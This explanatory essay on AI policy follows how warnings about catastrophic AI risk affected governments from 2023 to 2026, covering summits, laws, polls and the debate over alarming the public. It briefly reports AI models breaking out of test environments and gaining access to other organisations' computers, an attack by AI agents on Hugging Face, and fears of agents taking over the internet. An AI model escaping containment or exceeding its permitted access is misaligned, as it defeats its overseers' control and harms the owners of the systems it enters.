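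Governments acted too. In May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris summoned the heads of four leading AI companies to the White House. In July, seven companies promised to test their models' security before release, protect the models' weights and develop ways to label synthetic content. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests. The administration could build on its October 2022 "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and its January 2023 voluntary guide to managing AI risks.

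Biden's worries about AI had sources besides open letters. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a murderous AI as its villain, and that it gave him more to worry about. Officials who worry about AI may not have been persuaded by campaigners.

Britain changed course more sharply. On 29 March 2023, the government published a plan for light regulation with no new regulator. By 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was discussing "existential threats" with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He announced an international summit on 7 June, eight days after the same executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain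 also set up AISI. The warnings probably influenced the summit's subject, because ChatGPT alone gave Sunak no particular reason to focus on catastrophe. But the executives had also warned him in person, so the public statement may have added little.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before the pause letter, so the letter can't have caused it. EU governments had also agreed on a position that covered general-purpose models by December 2022, before the letter appeared. But the letter did reach the people writing the law. In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act published a reply. They found parts of the letter too alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and promised rules designed for the large models behind systems like ChatGPT.

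| Policy | What existed before the pause letter | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Voluntary guidance on AI | They remained voluntary |
| US executive order, October 2023 | The same guidance | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | A British plan for light regulation | AISI still tests models |
| EU AI Act, agreed December 2023 | A full proposal, dating from 2021 | It became law in 2024 |

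The most durable of the four laws was the one legislators had begun before the alarm. This fits what Birkland found, since European officials had a proposal ready and could add to it. The executive order, which officials wrote during the alarm, lasted less than 15 months because the next president disagreed with it. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, fit Downs's account, because both still exist although the attention that helped create them has faded.

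### The escapes and the resignation of 2026

The events of 2026 are a better test because they include actual incidents. In July, about a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to other organisations' computers. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards. They did so because of the incidents, without waiting for public pressure.

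*Pacing the Frontier* followed later in July, though its organisers had probably begun collecting signatures before the escapes became public. The escapes gave the statement an example that was easy to understand. In August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a detailed and widely shared account of the Hugging Face attack, drawing on the tens of thousands of messages the AI agents had exchanged.

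Political attention jumped only in September. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, backed him and said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade.

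Politicians responded quickly. Thompson (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that dozens of them around the world called for new safety rules. Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on the risks of AI, and Illinois governor JB Pritzker called for federal rules. Senator Bernie Sanders began drafting a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

It is less clear why this resignation had such an effect. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) lists several people who had left AI companies with similar warnings, including Geoffrey Hinton in 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo in 2024 and Mrinank Sharma earlier in 2026. None of them had set off a comparable reaction. Smith suggests that the Hugging Face attack or AI's solution of a famous mathematical problem may have prepared the public, or that people may simply have seen how much more capable AI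 had become.

The attack plausibly helps explain the political response. It was sudden, rare and suggested that worse could follow, though few members of the public suffered any harm. But politicians didn't respond in large numbers until seven weeks after it became public, which suggests that the attack alone was not enough either. Coxon's resignation gave journalists a person to interview and an accusation to report. One episode can't show how much each factor contributed, and chance may have played a large part in which post spread.

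Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace came out four days after the resignation. Smith presents it as a response to the public reaction, though Amodei gave other reasons. The outcry may have affected when he published and how readily his rivals agreed, even if it did not change his mind.

### What Washington and Beijing did

President Trump was unmoved. When asked about a slowdown on 13 September, he stressed that America was ahead of China. Smith mentions rumours that some of the president's advisers wanted him to act.

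Beijing's first response was hostile. Asked about Amodei's essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt international cooperation on AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The essay had combined its warning about AI and call for a slowdown with a demand that Beijing was bound to reject, continued limits on chip sales to China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety could look like if America also restricted China's access to computing power.

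Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, nevertheless discussed AI in Washington on 24 September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit. Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that their competition made aggressive joint action very difficult.

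The two governments had already planned this meeting, so the warnings did not bring it about. They had also talked about AI before. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold such talks, and officials met in Geneva the following May. The focus on incidents, however, looks like a response to the summer's escapes. In the week of the summit, OpenAI also called for secure channels for governments to share warnings about AI, but diplomats had probably settled most of the details by then.

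At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent called this one of the trip's main achievements. It extended a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but admitted they had not defined "minimum".

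Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. On the day of the meeting, Trump said he opposed strong rules to control AI and would not allow them. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's call for human control. Neither government agreed to limit training. Smith argues that campaigners still need to make China "properly scared", and these results suggest they may need to do the same with the White House.

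### The midterms and Britain's proposed compact

In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale describes AI as a newly prominent issue, but the candidates who raised it talked mostly about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

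The election result could still do more for regulation than the warnings did. Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely now, and WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas when the new Congress meets in January 2027. If Congress passes a bill, Coxon and the July signatories may have helped put safety rules into it, while voters angry about other things elected the majority. Trump would also have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override his veto.

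Britain again responded with diplomacy. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026).

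Burnham's warning closely resembles what AI company staff wrote in July, so they may well have influenced it. But Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that he wants international principles before the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee called for in September. An alarmed government can hold a summit much faster than it can pass a law, and may then use the summit as a reason to delay the law.

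The table gives rough judgments of what lay behind each response.

| Response in 2026 | Incidents | Warnings | Rivalry or elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies pause some tests | Main cause | Small part at most | None apparent |
| Politicians call for safety rules | Probably made people receptive | Immediate trigger | An approaching election gave them a motive |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Probably suggested the subject | May have added urgency | Talks were already planned, and rivalry kept the result modest |
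| Better prospects for a US law | Some part | Some part | Democratic victory was the main cause |
| Proposed Manchester Compact | Some part | Probably a large part | Britain's G20 presidency provided the occasion |

In most of these cases, the warnings affected what politicians talked about, and perhaps when, more than they affected whether anyone had the power and will to pass binding rules.

### What the polls show

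Americans worry about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) reaches that conclusion by comparing five surveys.

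Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found more nervousness about AI in Europe and North America, and more excitement in Asia and Latin America. A campaign that depends on alarm may therefore work in some of the countries needed for a worldwide pause but fail in others.

Most Americans wanted AI to slow down long before the warnings of 2026, so the high American figures don't prove that those warnings worked. In July 2023, the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, reported that 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8 per cent to speed it up. The questions and the groups surveyed differed between the two polls, so they can't show whether support has fallen. Despite that large majority in 2023, Congress had still not passed a general law on AI safety three years later.

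Polls of this kind measure what people think about AI when asked. Politicians also need to know how many people will vote on the issue, donate money or call their offices. These polls can therefore miss the effect of a warning that makes people care more about acting on opinions they already hold. Coxon's resignation may have had this effect, since it produced a rush of political statements in a country that was already worried. To check this, pollsters would have to ask people repeatedly which issues will decide their vote.

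### How alarm can fail

Attention can fade before officials finish their work. In autumn 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held closed forums on AI with executives, academics and campaigners. He and three colleagues published a "roadmap" in May 2024, but no general law followed. The subject had become less urgent for legislators, even though concern in the Pew surveys stayed at about half of Americans through 2025. The new Congress will meet four months after Coxon's resignation, and it may need another incident to keep AI near the top of its agenda.

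People who give warnings that seem false can also lose credibility. In 1976, after a new swine flu killed an American soldier, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme, because some recipients had developed a rare form of paralysis. The expected pandemic never came, and the episode damaged trust in public health officials.

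AI warnings face the same danger, especially those with dates. If no swarm of AI agents has come close to taking over the internet by late 2027, critics will say that Amodei's September 2026 warning was wrong, although he made it conditional on developers not slowing down. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) already argues that AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years. The post carries an advertisement for the AI company Mechanize, though Decker says the sponsor did not influence his views.

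A quiet decade would be weak evidence against a warning like Hubinger's. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that AI carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe over ten years or no risk at all. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the probability that the warning was right falls only from 50 per cent to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47 per cent.

Few people reason like this, and many would conclude that the experts had raised a false alarm. Campaigners can reduce the problem by stating probabilities and conditions, but cautious statements attract less attention.

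Other listeners distrust the warnings because they suspect the AI companies' motives. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Alexander answers that independent experts are just as worried. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The survey is good evidence that the worry is sincere, but not that the researchers' estimates are accurate, since nobody has experience of such an event.

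Public alarm can also lead opponents of regulation to organise. In August 2025, investors and executives in the AI industry launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict state regulation. Spending on that scale can deter legislators from voting for a safety bill they would otherwise support. So far it has achieved less than its donors hoped, since Transformer found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms and pro-safety groups did well.

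Finally, politicians may act quickly and badly. After a series of dog attacks in 1991, the British Parliament rushed through the Dangerous Dogs Act, which banned certain breeds. It became a standard example of hasty legislation, and hospital admissions for dog bites rose in the decades that followed.

The ban that Sanders was drafting in September would raise similar problems if Congress hurried it. A law that imprisons people for working on superintelligence has to define the term precisely enough for researchers to know which experiments are legal. Trump and Xi have agreed to use "super intelligence" as their name for AI in general. A badly written ban might also cover people who study how to control powerful models. But a long wait does not guarantee a good law, and campaigners can improve a quick one by preparing careful drafts before an incident.

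### Whether radical demands help moderate ones

A demand for a pause might also affect what people think of milder proposals. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines found an early example in the American civil rights movement, whose moderate organisations received more money from outside donors in the 1960s as radical groups grew more prominent. The effect can also be negative if radicals make the whole movement look unreasonable.

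Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a movement's radical groups increase support for its moderate ones in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). The 2,772 participants in two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers varied how radical the other group was and kept the description of the moderate group the same. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more.

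The details are less encouraging for pause campaigners, because the effect came from radical tactics and not from a radical agenda alone. Signing an open letter for a pause is a very moderate tactic, though the agenda is radical, so the experiments give little reason to expect that such a letter will make audits or incident reporting more popular. Some campaigners have gone further, for example by blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices or going on hunger strike outside Anthropic and DeepMind in 2025. Those actions are closer to what the experiments tested, though much milder than destroying property.

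A real campaign has produced similar results. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The researchers could not randomly assign who heard about the protest, so something else may explain part of the link. Neither study measured whether legislators changed their votes.

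Events in AI politics could suggest that radical demands help moderate proposals or that they hurt them. Two months after the pause letter, Altman asked the US Senate to license powerful models, a proposal that may have looked moderate beside a pause. But in September 2026, the Speaker of the House answered calls for a slower pace by rejecting a moratorium. He may have found the moderate idea easier to dismiss by treating it as the radical one. Researchers could test the effect directly with a simple experiment. They would describe a proposal for compulsory safety audits to all participants, tell some about a demand for a ban and others about a blockade, and compare support for the audits. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on AI headlines tested warnings, so they don't show whether radical demands affect support for moderate proposals.

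### Whether to involve the public

People who agree that AI could be catastrophic still disagree about whether to alarm the public. Katja Grace (2026), who has led large surveys of AI researchers, argues for doing so in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She argues that regulating AI too little would be far worse than regulating it too much, and that badly designed rules usually just slow it down. She thinks a society that stopped developing AI would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without starting again. She also rejects the idea of the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" whose awakening could lead to anything.

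In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), LessWrong contributor wolajacy replies directly to her second claim, arguing that AI's rapid progress depends on the momentum of investment. He argues that a pause would break that momentum, frighten investors and probably start an "AI winter", a long period with little money for research. In his view, never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

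Grace's view has some historical support. AI research went through such winters in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, and recovered from both. Each lasted years, and many supporters of a pause would consider a delay that long a success, even though investors would consider it a disaster. Germany's nuclear moratorium, which was meant to be temporary but became permanent, fits wolajacy's view better. But Germany had other sources of electricity, and a country that permanently gave up advanced AI would be giving up far more.

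Others object to one way of raising the alarm, which its critics call SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Its supporters want employees of frontier companies to resign and tell the world why, as Coxon did, and want the companies to stop even if their rivals continue. Decker, who, like Alexander, opposes SURA, thinks this would gamble everything on politics, because the leading companies would have given up their lead for nothing if governments then failed to act.

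Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, points out in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause and that the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they seem. He also says that resigning from a major company while raising the alarm "obviously works". Coxon's case shows that it can work, but the earlier resignations on Smith's list show that it often has much less effect, and each one removes a worried person from the company.

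In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticizes Alexander's fallback plan. He describes it as one in which the more responsible companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, then use their lead to make it safer before rivals catch up. He thinks this is in practice the same as openly racing for dominance. He has only medium confidence in his own views.

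Grace's argument is most persuasive when bad rules cause delay, which she considers the lesser danger. But bad rules don't always cause delay. A frightened public might support a national race to build superintelligence before China, or a ban that sends research to less careful countries. In September 2026, however, most of the politicians who responded to Coxon called for safety rules, and a few weeks later most Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast. So far, the American public has reacted more as Grace expects than as her opponents fear.
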